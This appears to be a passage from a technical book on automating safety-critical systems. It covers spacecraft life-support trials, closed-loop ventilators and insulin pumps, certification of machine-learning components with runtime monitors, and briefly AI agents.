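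In *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues describe the software that moved gases between the people, the wheat, the incinerator and the storage tanks. The bottom of its three layers operated pumps and valves, the middle one chose procedures and put them in order, and the top one planned ahead for events such as a harvest.

The software ran continuously from 6 October to 19 December. In earlier tests, engineers had staffed the controls for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The new software usually required six to eight hours of human work a week, plus six for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With incinerations every four days, the total comes to between 16 and 19 hours a week, excluding planting and harvesting.

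People remained in the control room because other parts of the life support system were not automated. They also suspended the software when running it would have been dangerous, for example to stop it from injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while somebody was inside. Some of the wheat died when nutrients leached away, and staff had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrients by hand.

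### Sixteen months of water recycling

The same group then automated an experimental water recycler. Volunteers supplied urine and wastewater from showers and hand washing, but no crew depended on the system. Microbes removed most of the organic matter, and a reverse osmosis unit forced the water through fine membranes to remove salts. An evaporator recovered more water from the remaining brine, and a final unit removed traces of contamination.

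Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery report in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* that their control software ran around the clock for sixteen months, from January 2001 to April 2002, and that it ran unattended for 98.75% of the test. The percentage is based on 6,684 hours out of 6,768, or 282 days, which roughly matches the main series of trials from its restart in March 2001 to 25 December. It measures how long the software ran unattended, not how reliably the plant produced clean water.

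During "unattended" operation, an engineer still checked the system remotely every six hours, including at weekends, and went to the laboratory when necessary. Hardware failures halted the recycler about 25 times, and the team had to replace almost every computer in the control system.

Combining the units made the software more complicated. For example, when the evaporator ran alone, the procedure for pumping out its water tank had to cover only two situations. Connecting the evaporator to the rest of the plant added five more, and the engineers had to rewrite the parts that covered the original two.

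A more serious weakness was that the pumps stayed at their last settings when the programs controlling them crashed. About every six weeks, a corrupted network message stopped the middle layer of the software, and about an hour later the pump programs crashed too. In one case, a pump emptied its tank and pushed air into the purification beds. In another, the reverse osmosis unit sucked in air, which ruined its membranes. The Avro RJ85's yaw damper had a similar problem, because its actuator froze wherever it was.

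The engineers added a watchdog timer to each subsystem to handle network failures. If a subsystem received nothing from the middle layer for five minutes, it put its own equipment into a safe state. The timers protected the plant from these failures for the rest of the test.

Staff came to trust the software only gradually. During preliminary trials in 2000, a failing power supply repeatedly reset a control computer, which stopped the flow of water to the microbes. The microbes could survive only five or six hours without water, and they took two weeks to regrow after the first failure. After more resets, the staff took the plant off automatic control because they judged that a pump was less likely to fail than the controller. They kept watch day and night until the software was back in control and detected a failed pump.

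The software kept tubing clear better than people could. A film of microbes kept building up inside eight long coils, and staff could not keep up with clearing each one with a blast of air, even when they began working at night and at weekends. The engineers added a program that checked the pressures every hour and cleared the coil that needed it most. Towards the end, a few coils still needed cleaning by hand.

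### Calibration, sampling and repair

Sensors drifted during both tests, and engineers had to recalibrate them, but it was difficult to decide when. If a reading rises slowly over a month, the water may be getting worse or the sensor may be drifting, and the reading alone doesn't show which. The yaw damper had the same observability problem with the pilot's intentions. A second instrument or a known reference sample can settle the question, but a person has to supply it.

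Manual sampling continues on the space station because in-line instruments can't identify every contaminant. One can measure how well water conducts electricity, which reveals dissolved salts but not most microbes. Another can measure total organic carbon without identifying the compounds. The NASA study *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) notes that the crew still helps check drinking water and the cleanliness of surfaces. People on the ground do nearly all the analysis of the station's sensor data.

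Software could make better use of existing instruments. *Space AI* (2025) suggests combining readings of conductivity, cloudiness, pressure drops and trace chemicals to detect contamination earlier than a fixed limit on each reading would. It considers decision support the most credible role for AI in life support, with conventional controllers still in charge. Such a program could prompt the crew to take a sample sooner, but they would still need samples to detect a contaminant that no sensor responds to.

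People are needed most for repair. The wick in the water test's evaporator lasted about 45 days, and staff had to dry it out and replace it. On the space station, an astronaut does this kind of work.

### How long a crew can wait

A failure of carbon dioxide removal sounds like an emergency, but in a large cabin it develops slowly. Suppose four people produce 4.2 kg of carbon dioxide a day in 100 cubic metres of well-mixed air at sea-level pressure. The time for the concentration to rise from c₁ to c₂ is

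t = V × ρ × (c₂ − c₁) / m

where V is the volume of the cabin, ρ is the density of carbon dioxide (about 1.84 kg per cubic metre at 20 °C) and m is the mass produced each day. If removal stops when the level is 0.3%, it reaches 2% after

100 × 1.84 × (0.02 − 0.003) / 4.2 ≈ 0.74 days

or about 18 hours. Some people get headaches well below 2%, so the crew would want to act sooner, but the level takes more than seven hours to reach even 1%. Oxygen is less urgent still. With no supply at all, it would take about a day and a half to fall from 21% to 17%.

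An alarm set at 0.6% would sound after about three hours, leaving nearly 15 hours before the level reached 2%. That is ample time for a manual override, even if the crew has to wake up, consult the ground and replace a fan. Automatic repair would save the crew trouble but add little safety. A reliable alarm sensor and an easily replaced part are more valuable, which supports NASA's change of priorities.

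The result depends on the volume of air. In a capsule with 10 cubic metres, the same crew would have less than two hours. The result also depends on the fans working. Without gravity, warm breath does not rise, so carbon dioxide can collect around the face of someone who is asleep while a sensor across the cabin still shows 0.3%. A stopped fan therefore needs to trigger its own alarm.

Badger estimates that excess oxygen or a water leak on a spacecraft can become critical within minutes, and a pressure problem within minutes or hours. These failures need an automatic first response, such as closing a valve, before anyone investigates.

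### The space station's leak in 2026

Even a slow leak can require a difficult human decision. On 5 June 2026, a leak in a Russian module of the station doubled from one pound of air a day to two, according to Geo News' *Nasa reverses evacuation alert order for astronauts aboard space station* (2026). The station holds roughly 1,200 kg of air, so it was losing less than 0.1% a day, which stored gas could easily replace.

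NASA officials objected when two cosmonauts planned to use a saw to reach a crack that was leaking air from the International Space Station. allAfrica's *Cracks in the International Space Station Are Causing Air Leaks* (2026) reports that the plan involved removing a load-bearing bracket. Mission control in Houston ordered the other five people aboard to shelter in their docked capsule, and let them out about two hours later, after Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, had paused the work. Crews had already patched the cracks repeatedly with sealant, and Roscosmos has since told NASA that it will close off the damaged tunnel.

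A pressure controller can keep adding air, but people have to decide whether cutting a bracket is a sensible way to reach a crack, and the two agencies could not agree on that. Closing the tunnel is simpler because the system then no longer has to keep the leaking section pressurised.

A bill before the US Congress would extend the station's life by two years, to 2032, while companies develop replacements. The first may be Vast's Haven-1, which is unlikely to fly before 2027. It would host crews for up to a month and rely heavily on a docked capsule for air and power. Crews on such short stays can use stored supplies, which avoids much of the recycling that has been hard to automate.

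### When nobody is aboard

An empty spacecraft is easier to look after because it has no crew to supply with air, but harder because no one is there to change a filter. Badger's study concerns a ship that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew works on the surface, during a stay of about 500 days. The Sun would block nearly all communication with Earth for two or three weeks, and Mars would block it for an hour of every two-hour orbit. NASA's 2018 plans for a small station near the Moon included similar empty periods, with only eight hours of communication a week.

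Without a crew, most of the ship's subsystems would work much as before, but life support would change completely. The oxygen supply and the water recycler would shut down. The air would be colder, drier and at a lower pressure, and only nitrogen would replace what leaked out. Fans, heaters and air monitors would keep running, because condensation could damage equipment and encourage microbes. The design Badger considers has no automatic way to detect and clean up loose water.

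The table compares how the equipment worked in 2018 with Badger's targets for an empty ship.

| Job | Time between human commands, 2018 | Target | Time before a fault becomes critical, 2018 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning the air | Minutes | Days to months | Minutes to months | Hours to months |
| Managing pressure | Minutes | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Managing water | Hours | Weeks to months | Minutes to weeks | Hours to months |

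Turning off the recycler makes these targets much easier to meet. If the Johnson Space Center's recycler halted at a constant rate of 25 times a year, the chance of its running for three weeks without a halt would be

e^(−25 × 3/52) ≈ 0.24

That hardware was experimental. A flight model should perform better, but the improvement would have to be large before anyone could sensibly leave it unattended while the spacecraft is behind the Sun.

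Restarting is harder than staying dormant. Before the crew returns, the ship has to raise the pressure, restore the oxygen, warm the air and remove any fumes that its materials have given off. Pumps and fans can fail to start after months of disuse, so the ship may have to run them occasionally. Badger also recommends comparing two ways to operate valves without the crew, either with a motor on every valve or with a mobile robot. Early evidence from offshore oil platforms suggested that robots would be cheaper.

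NASA has demonstrated software for managing a dormant habitat, but the demonstration tested the power supply much more thoroughly than life support. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft Habitat* (Aaseng, Frank and colleagues) describes a test over several days at the Johnson Space Center, with 13 real or simulated electrical loads and eight scenarios. The main challenge was a 55-minute eclipse, when the habitat would have to run on batteries.

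In the hardest scenario, a failed switch cut off one of the two batteries five minutes into the eclipse. The software turned off the three loads with the lowest priority. The other loads would still have used about 1.20 kWh during the eclipse, and the remaining battery could safely supply only 1.13 kWh. The software therefore turned off a rack of experiments for 30 minutes, the longest its freezer could go without power. This reduced consumption to 1.10 kWh.

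The first loads the software turned off were the oxygen generator's fan, a cabin air fan and the atmosphere monitor. Badger's plan would shut down oxygen generation in an empty ship but keep ventilation and air monitoring running. Losing those two for less than an hour would probably do little harm in an empty cabin. Turning them off could be dangerous with a crew asleep on board, so the software's priorities have to change when people arrive.

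Only one scenario involved a life support fault. The software received data showing a fault in a unit that recovers hydrogen from methane, and it correctly kept that unit and the Sabatier reactor off. No equipment was processing air during the test. The fault-management software covered 152 ways for the power system to fail but only five for life support, and Aaseng and colleagues say the number of possible faults in the two air-processing units is vastly greater. The software also planned only two hours ahead, while a ship at Mars would have to operate on its own for weeks.

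Badger's plan therefore includes a fallback in case the ship cannot make its cabin habitable again or confirm that it has. The returning crew would enter in protective equipment, including spacesuits if necessary, and restore life support by hand.

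## Life support in hospitals

A hospital ventilator pushes air and oxygen through a tube into a patient's windpipe. If it stops, a patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes, whereas a spacecraft crew has hours after carbon dioxide removal fails in a large cabin. But hospitals have staff close by at all hours, so a machine can take over some of their tasks without having to run unattended.

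### How a closed-loop ventilator works

On a conventional ventilator, clinicians choose the settings and change them after checking the monitors and blood tests. A closed-loop ventilator changes many of the settings itself. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients*, describe one such mode, INTELLiVENT-ASV, which has two main loops:

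- **Carbon dioxide:** a sensor in the breathing circuit measures the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out. The ventilator responds by changing the minute volume, which is the amount of gas the patient breathes in a minute. If the patient is breathing actively, it goes by their breathing rate instead.
- **Oxygen:** a pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the finger, shines light through the skin to estimate the oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The ventilator responds by changing the share of oxygen in the gas and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths (PEEP).

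The ventilator also has to divide the minute volume into breaths. Large breaths can injure the lungs, but small ones are inefficient, because part of every breath fills only the airways, where the blood cannot absorb oxygen. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a site that reviews critical care research, the ventilator uses formulas by Otis and Mead to find the best combination. Otis's formula gives the breathing rate that takes the least work:

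f = (√(1 + 4π² · RC · VA / VD) − 1) / (2π² · RC)

Here f is the number of breaths per second, VA is the volume of fresh gas that must reach the deep lung each second, and VD is the volume of the airways. RC, the resistance of the airways multiplied by the stretchiness of the lungs, measures how slowly the lungs empty.

Suppose a patient needs 4.3 litres of fresh gas a minute and has airways that hold 0.15 litres. If RC is 0.6 seconds, the formula gives about 13 breaths a minute of 0.49 litres each. If the lungs stiffen until RC halves, the formula gives 16 breaths of 0.42 litres. A ventilator that keeps measuring the lungs can make this change without anyone having to notice that they have stiffened.

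Clinicians still choose the targets by telling the ventilator whether the patient has normal lungs, acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe lung injury), long-standing high carbon dioxide or a brain injury. They can override the preset targets for each condition, and they set PEEP by hand for patients with long-standing high carbon dioxide or a brain injury. The ventilator can test whether a patient is ready to breathe alone by reducing its support for about 30 minutes, but a clinician decides when to remove the breathing tube.

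### When a correct loop acts wrongly

Neither sensor directly measures the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the arteries, so a control loop can do the opposite of what the patient needs. Most pulse oximeters count haemoglobin that carries carbon monoxide as haemoglobin that carries oxygen, so a loop would give less oxygen to a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning, who needs as much as possible. A large clot in the lungs reduces the blood flow through them, so the patient breathes out less carbon dioxide while more of it builds up in the arteries. A loop that followed only the exhaled reading would then reduce the patient's breathing. A blood test reveals both errors, but someone has to suspect a problem and take the sample.

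A finger sensor that has slipped can also give a plausible but false number. If it reads too low, the loop will add oxygen that the patient doesn't need, even though the software and the valves are working correctly.

The right target can change too. *Brain protective ventilation in acute brain injury patients*, a trial of automated ventilation, describes clinicians who lowered the carbon dioxide target when pressure rose inside the skull. The ventilator does not measure that pressure, and no sensor can detect that a patient and their family have decided to stop intensive treatment and prioritise comfort. In either case, the automated system will keep adjusting treatment to meet the old target until someone intervenes.

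An assessor can deal with this as with the yaw damper, by narrowing the function. A machine may be able to keep a patient's oxygen saturation between 92% and 96% while a clinician considers that range right. The broader function of giving the patient the right breathing support depends on facts the machine cannot sense.

### The US Air Force trial

The US Air Force wants automatic oxygen control because medics may have to look after many casualties at once with limited oxygen. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Mechanical Ventilation* page reports that the system made 306 adjustments in 12 hours (about one every 2.4 minutes), compared with 10 by clinicians (one every 72 minutes).

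This appears to be the trial that the ventilator maker ZOLL ran with the Air Force. According to DecenTrialz's *FiO2 Closed Loop Control Ventilation*, the trial used a PID-type controller, the kind used in a car's cruise control. Syfrah (2016), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists a plan to randomly assign 210 trauma and surgical patients to automatic or manual control for 12 hours. The investigators excluded patients whose oximeters could not get a reliable signal.

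The adjustment count shows that the machine responds more often than people do, but AFRL does not say whether the figures are per patient or what happened to the patients. A badly tuned control loop also makes many adjustments as it swings above and below its target. An assessor would need to know how long patients spent in the target range and whether they recovered sooner.

### Better readings and better outcomes

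Two large trials from 2026 measured both patients' readings and their progress. One of them, SAVE-O2 AI, tested automatic oxygen adjustment on 300 adults at four US hospitals who were breathing for themselves and received oxygen through a mask or nasal tube (Douin, *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults*). For up to 72 hours, a machine adjusted the flow for 152 of them and staff adjusted it for the other 148.

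The ACTiVE trial tested INTELLiVENT-ASV in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The researchers randomised 1,514 patients and sought written consent after treatment had begun. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) covers the 1,201 patients for whom they obtained it. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with death counting as zero.

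| | SAVE-O2 AI: automatic | SAVE-O2 AI: manual | ACTiVE: automatic | ACTiVE: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Saturation in range 85% of the time | 63% | 26.9% in a critical zone | 45.0% |
| Recovery (median) | Off oxygen after 1.05 days | 1.15 days | 16.7 ventilator-free days | 16.3 days |
| Deaths within 28 days | 2.6% (in hospital) | 3.4% (in hospital) | 37.2% | 36.5% |

The machines improved the readings in both trials, but neither trial showed that patients did better. In ACTiVE, fewer patients in the automatic group had severe shortages of oxygen (16.0% versus 21.1%) or needed rescue treatments such as lying face down (14.4% versus 20.3%). Those differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The data on ventilation quality came from only 13% of patients.

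ACTiVE rules out a large increase in the risk of death with automatic ventilation but not a modest one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% lower to 25% higher. The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automatic ventilation is therefore a little too strong. The comparison was also demanding, because specialists gave the manual group careful, standardised care. A hospital with fewer staff might gain more from automation, or might be slower to notice when it went wrong.

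In SAVE-O2 AI, automatic control improved the readings mostly by avoiding too much oxygen. Time above the range fell from 29% under manual control to 9% under automatic control, while time with low oxygen fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%. Another appraisal, Critical Care Reviews' *SAVE-O2 AI*, notes that several large trials in ventilated patients have reduced oxygen exposure without reducing deaths. If brief periods of slightly high oxygen do little harm, preventing them will not help patients much.

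The size of the improvement also depended on which sensor measured it. Each patient wore two oximeters, usually on opposite hands, one connected to the machine and the other used by the hospital. Automatic control added 28 percentage points to the time in range according to the machine's sensor and 14 according to the hospital's. A feedback loop keeps its own sensor's reading on target, even if that reading is wrong. If the hospital's sensor reads four points higher on a particular patient, a machine that holds its own reading at 93% will leave the other at 97%, which is out of range. An assessor should therefore judge a loop using a sensor that the loop does not use.

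Average time in the target oxygen range can also improve even as patients spend more time with low oxygen. In one trial of very small newborns, reviewed in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support*, automatic control raised the time in range from 33% to 58%. The time below 85% saturation also rose, from 11% to 14%, although the most severe shortages became less common.

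### Five loops on three pigs

Intensive care involves more than supporting breathing. In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) connected five automatic control loops to each of three healthy, anaesthetised pigs for 72 hours. The loops regulated fluids, exhaled carbon dioxide, and the glucose, calcium and acidity of the blood. Nobody adjusted the controlled settings, and autopsies found no damage.

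Glucose and carbon dioxide stayed within normal limits in 98% of measurements, while a measure of the blood's acid balance did so in 89% and calcium in 73%. Calcium did worst partly because the loops interfered with one another, even though each controller followed its own rule correctly. When the fluid loop gave more fluid, the calcium level dropped, and the calcium loop reacted late because it received blood test results only every two hours. When the fluid loop cut back, glucose rose because there was less fluid to dilute the sugar solution. Klingert and colleagues conclude that the loops need to communicate, so that the calcium controller, for example, can respond to extra fluid before the next test.

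The pigs' position also affected the fluid loop, which measured how blood pressure changed during a brief rise in airway pressure. These measurements usually indicated a need for much more fluid when a pig was on its back than when it was on its side. The controller had no input for position, so it could not distinguish a need for more fluid from the effect of turning the pig over.

People still turned the pigs, cleared their airways and adjusted a drug that prevents blood clots. The anaesthetic ran at a fixed rate. The loops ran for 216 hours without intervention, but that is too short to show much about their reliability. By the 3/T rule, the system could still need intervention as often as once every 72 hours, even in healthy pigs. Sick patients change faster and in more ways.

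### Insulin and the unannounced meal

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. This works well overnight, but the sensor cannot detect a meal until glucose starts to rise, and glucose can then rise faster than the insulin can act. Most systems therefore ask users to announce meals, often with an estimate of the carbohydrate, so that the pump can start early.

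Without an announcement, the system has to detect the meal from its effect on glucose. Suppose glucose starts to rise 10 minutes after the first bite, the sensor lags by another 10, and the controller needs 15 minutes of rising readings to detect a meal, for a total delay of 35 minutes. If insulin acts most strongly an hour after delivery, its effect peaks 95 minutes after the first bite instead of 60. A larger dose cannot safely make up the lost time, because the insulin will keep working after the body has absorbed the food, and the pump cannot remove it.

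Klingert and colleagues report that 98% of their pigs' glucose readings were within limits. They compare this with earlier studies of automated insulin pumps, which kept glucose in range 71% of the time on average. Glucose was easier to control in the pigs because the controller itself set the flow of sugar solution, whereas an insulin controller has to compensate for whatever sugar the patient eats.

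A drug that slows digestion, such as pramlintide, can give the insulin more time to act. Another compromise is to let the user announce a meal by picking a preset size instead of counting carbohydrate. The pump can still start early, but with a rougher estimate of the dose. This may be worthwhile for someone who finds counting exhausting or often gets it wrong.

Designers can also add an actuator. A Dutch system has a second pump for glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so it can correct an overdose of insulin. It still detects an unannounced meal only when glucose rises, but it can then give a larger dose of insulin because glucagon can partly reverse the effect.

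### Fallback modes

A medical loop also needs a plan for losing its sensor. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10, published in 2007 and amended in 2013 and 2020, sets requirements for developing physiologic closed-loop controllers, which adjust a treatment based on measurements of the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on these devices in September 2023. It is not legally binding, but it describes the evidence the agency expects from manufacturers.

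Both documents describe a fallback mode, which the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment automatically. The designer has to decide what triggers this mode, what treatment the patient receives in it, and how staff will know the device has entered it. The FDA's guidance also covers sensor quality, differences between patients, and the risk that clinicians will rely too much on the device.

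The best fallback depends on which error causes harm sooner. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor typically returns to a preset background dose, because an overdose can be fatal. A ventilator cannot stop, and too little oxygen is usually a more urgent danger than too much. If the ventilator in the Air Force project loses the oximeter signal, it turns off automatic control, keeps the oxygen at its current level, and sounds and displays alarms. ZOLL Medical considers this equivalent to current practice, in which the oxygen stays constant until a clinician changes it.

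Clinicians often give more oxygen than the patient needs at that moment, as they did in SAVE-O2 AI, and the excess leaves a margin if the patient gets worse. An automatic loop removes most of that margin, so if the sensor falls off, the ventilator holds an oxygen level that was just enough just before. An assessor should ask whether the fallback should add some oxygen, and how quickly someone will respond to the alarm.

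A fallback mode that responds only to a missing signal does not protect against a false one. During SAVE-O2 AI, a poor oximeter signal led the machine to raise one sleeping patient's oxygen to 15 litres a minute, the most it could deliver, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The investigators then required humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute, which makes a high flow less irritating but does not prevent the error. Comparing the two oximeters before a large increase would address the error more directly. So would limiting how far the machine can raise the flow on its own, provided that a patient who needed more oxygen could still get it quickly.

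The staff also have to hear the alarm. The machine in SAVE-O2 AI sounded its alarm only in the patient's room, so the hospitals kept the second oximeter connected to their central monitors. Testers should loosen the sensor, move it about and remove it, and time how long staff take to arrive in each case.

### Whether the clinician can leave

*Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia* (Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues, 2020) argues that repetitive adjustments suit machines because clinicians get tired, bored and less vigilant. In one trial of 186 patients, a system that delivered drugs for unconsciousness, pain relief and muscle relaxation controlled the first two better than clinicians did. Yet many well-tested systems are still not in daily use in hospitals.

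Automation reduces the number of manual ventilator adjustments. In a study of 24 patients with ARDS, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, staff typically made two adjustments in 48 hours with the automatic mode and 17 without it. But if each adjustment takes two minutes, the automatic mode saves only half an hour in two days. Not having to watch the patient's readings would save more time, but the number of adjustments does not show whether staff could safely stop watching.

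Researchers disagree about whether studies have shown that automation reduces staff workload. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 51 randomised trials as evidence that automated ventilation does. Schultz, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the ACTiVE trial, note in *Beyond equipoise* that it did not measure workload. They argue that automation could reduce the work, increase it or move it, since staff have to learn the system and check what it does. *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients* (Kelley, 2026), the university's announcement of SAVE-O2 AI, claims a lower workload in its subheading but later says that future studies will examine this.

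The strongest evidence for keeping clinicians involved is how selective the trials had to be. SAVE-O2 AI screened 2,663 patients and randomised 303. It excluded 1,455 who were about to stop needing oxygen and 252 who were likely to need stronger support. ACTiVE excluded people with severe obesity, certain lung conditions, and nerve or muscle diseases that can prolong ventilation. These exclusions are reasonable for a trial, but they define the operating domain for which there is evidence, and somebody has to notice when a patient leaves it, which can happen within an hour.

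Clinicians who rarely adjust a ventilator may also lose the skill to take over, as Bainbridge warned of process operators. Hospitals can schedule practice, but the patients who need a clinician to take over will often be the most difficult ones.

On present evidence, a machine can reasonably adjust the oxygen of a stable patient within a range that a clinician has chosen, with an independent alarm and a nurse on call. The alarm should respond to a rise in the oxygen supplied as well as to the patient's oxygen saturation. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* warns that automatic control may mask a newborn's decline by supplying more and more oxygen, which could delay urgent treatment. Similarly, an adult's saturation may read 93% all night while the oxygen needed to maintain it rises from 2 litres a minute at midnight to 8 at four in the morning.

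## Machine learning and AI agents as subsystems

Engineers wrote the rules that a yaw damper or a ventilator follows, so an assessor can read them. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from examples. To build a component that finds runways, developers collect thousands of photographs and mark the runway in each. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple calculations, until the network's answers mostly match the marks. The network can then find runways in new photographs, which is very hard to do with a handwritten rule. But it may contain millions of numbers, and nobody can read its rule from them.

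### What changes when the rule is learned

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a learned component's behaviour is determined by data rather than by instructions, as in ordinary software. Their working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways. A programmer can specify a thermostat completely: heat below 19 °C, stop above 21 °C. But nobody can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the training examples must serve as the specification, and they omit anything the developers did not photograph.

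A learned rule can be wrong for several reasons. The chosen type of model may be too simple to represent the right rule (approximation error). The training examples are only a sample, so the rule that fits them best may not be the best rule overall (estimation error). The algorithm may stop before it finds the best fit (optimisation error). An assessor should ask which error is largest, because more training examples will not help a model that is too simple.

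A learned component also gives no sure sign that an input is unlike anything in its training. Many image classifiers turn their raw scores, z, into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a network knows only the classes "clear runway", "aircraft" and "vehicle", and a deer on the runway produces scores of 6, 1 and 0. The probability of a clear runway comes out as

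e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 403 / 407 ≈ 0.99

The probabilities have to add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained on, and "deer" is not one of them. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the detector is usually statistical too and misses some of them.

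Updates to a neural network are harder to check than updates to ordinary software, because retraining can change any of the network's weights. Suppose version 1 gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong, version 2 gets 80 wrong, and 50 of those images are the same. Version 2 has corrected 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, so it is more accurate on average, but staff now face 30 failures they have never seen. An assessor should ask for a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

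### Testing a camera that steers an aircraft on the ground

In 2020 Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and his colleagues worked on a network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline.

The designers can state the operating domain, such as one airport in dry weather and daylight, but not the network's response to everything the camera might see there. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take more than 10^24,000 forms. The designers can only sample the conditions and count the errors, so much of the predictability test becomes a question of reliability.

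The system does better on the sensing test, because other instruments can measure position on an airfield. A satellite receiver and a map provide an independent check that still works when low sun hides the painted line. The steering and brakes are conventional.

The reliability test should count pictures as separate trials only if they differ enough. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour, but successive pictures are nearly identical, so an hour in steady light is closer to one trial than to 108,000. If the network handled every picture correctly and the team counted each as a trial, the 3/T rule would make its error rate seem to be below 1 in 36,000. The team needs to test the network on many different mornings, with varied shadows and wet patches. The need to cover so many conditions makes it impractical to show by trials alone that the network is safe enough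 to steer an airliner unaided.

### The runtime monitor

Engineers can avoid having to prove much about the network by surrounding it with simpler parts that they can check. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that does the job well, a simple backup that does it safely, and a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in control:

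1. The complex controller, here the network, steers the aircraft.
2. Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the aircraft would end up if the backup took over now.
3. If the aircraft would stay within its safe limits, the network keeps control. If the margin has nearly gone, the monitor switches to the backup.
4. The backup brings the aircraft to a safe state, in this case by braking to a stop. The network regains control only under conditions that the designers have written down.

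The monitor has to switch before the aircraft reaches the edge, while the backup can still prevent harm. If the aircraft is heading towards the edge of the pavement at an angle θ, the monitor must act when the remaining gap is

d = (v·t + v² / 2a) × sin θ + e

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, a is the deceleration, and e is the largest error in the measured position. In an invented example, an aircraft taxis at 8 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 2 metres per second squared, a worst angle of 10 degrees and a position error of 2 metres. The monitor must act while 5.5 metres remain. On a taxiway 15 metres wide, an aircraft whose wheels span 6 metres has only 4.5 metres on each side when centred, so the monitor would stop it even on the centreline. At 4 metres per second the required distance falls to 3 metres, which leaves the network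 1.5 metres on each side for steering.

The arrangement also means that less has to be proved about the network and more about the monitor and backup. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such error in 10,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Trials can establish the network's error rate, and engineers can support the figure for the monitor and backup by analysing those simpler parts, provided that nothing disables the network and the monitor together. The F-16's collision avoidance system works in the same way, with the pilot in place of the network.

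A runtime monitor works only if it can sense a danger in time to act. A satellite receiver and a map show where the taxiway ends, but not where someone has parked a fuel truck. A radar that measures distance could reveal the truck without recognising it. If only a second neural network can detect the danger, the monitor relies on the same kind of unpredictable component it was meant to check. A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to, which is harder to find in flight because the aircraft cannot stop.

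The aviation standard for this arrangement is ASTM International's F3269, which calls the approach run-time assurance. The first version, in 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems generally. Cofer and his colleagues based their taxiing demonstration on the standard.

### Rules for learned components

Europe has gone further than the United States in drafting aviation rules for machine learning, but its proposals stop short of full automation. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA classified AI systems by how much authority a person keeps.

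| EASA level | What the machine does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | Supplies information or supports a decision | Decides, with full authority |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under a person's direction | Directs the machine, with full authority |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Monitors, and shares authority |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Steps in after an alert |
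| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Nothing |

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject for consultation in November 2025. The proposal covers only levels 1 and 2, so it leaves out the person on call, the one human job compatible with full automation, which first appears at level 3A. It also leaves out systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

The FAA has no separate certification rule for learned components. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, because a safety case for one version may not hold for the next. Existing rules still apply to both kinds. They don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so a designer cannot let an airliner's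 safety depend on one neural network.

Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan for updating it. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits retraining on more data of the same kind, but not a change in what the device is for.

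### From a component to an agent

An AI agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, and software that lets the model use tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

AI agents are weakest on predictability. Even when a task seems bounded, such as fixing a bug, the agent may read any file or web page as it works, including text that somebody wrote to mislead it, so its operating domain is any text that can reach it.

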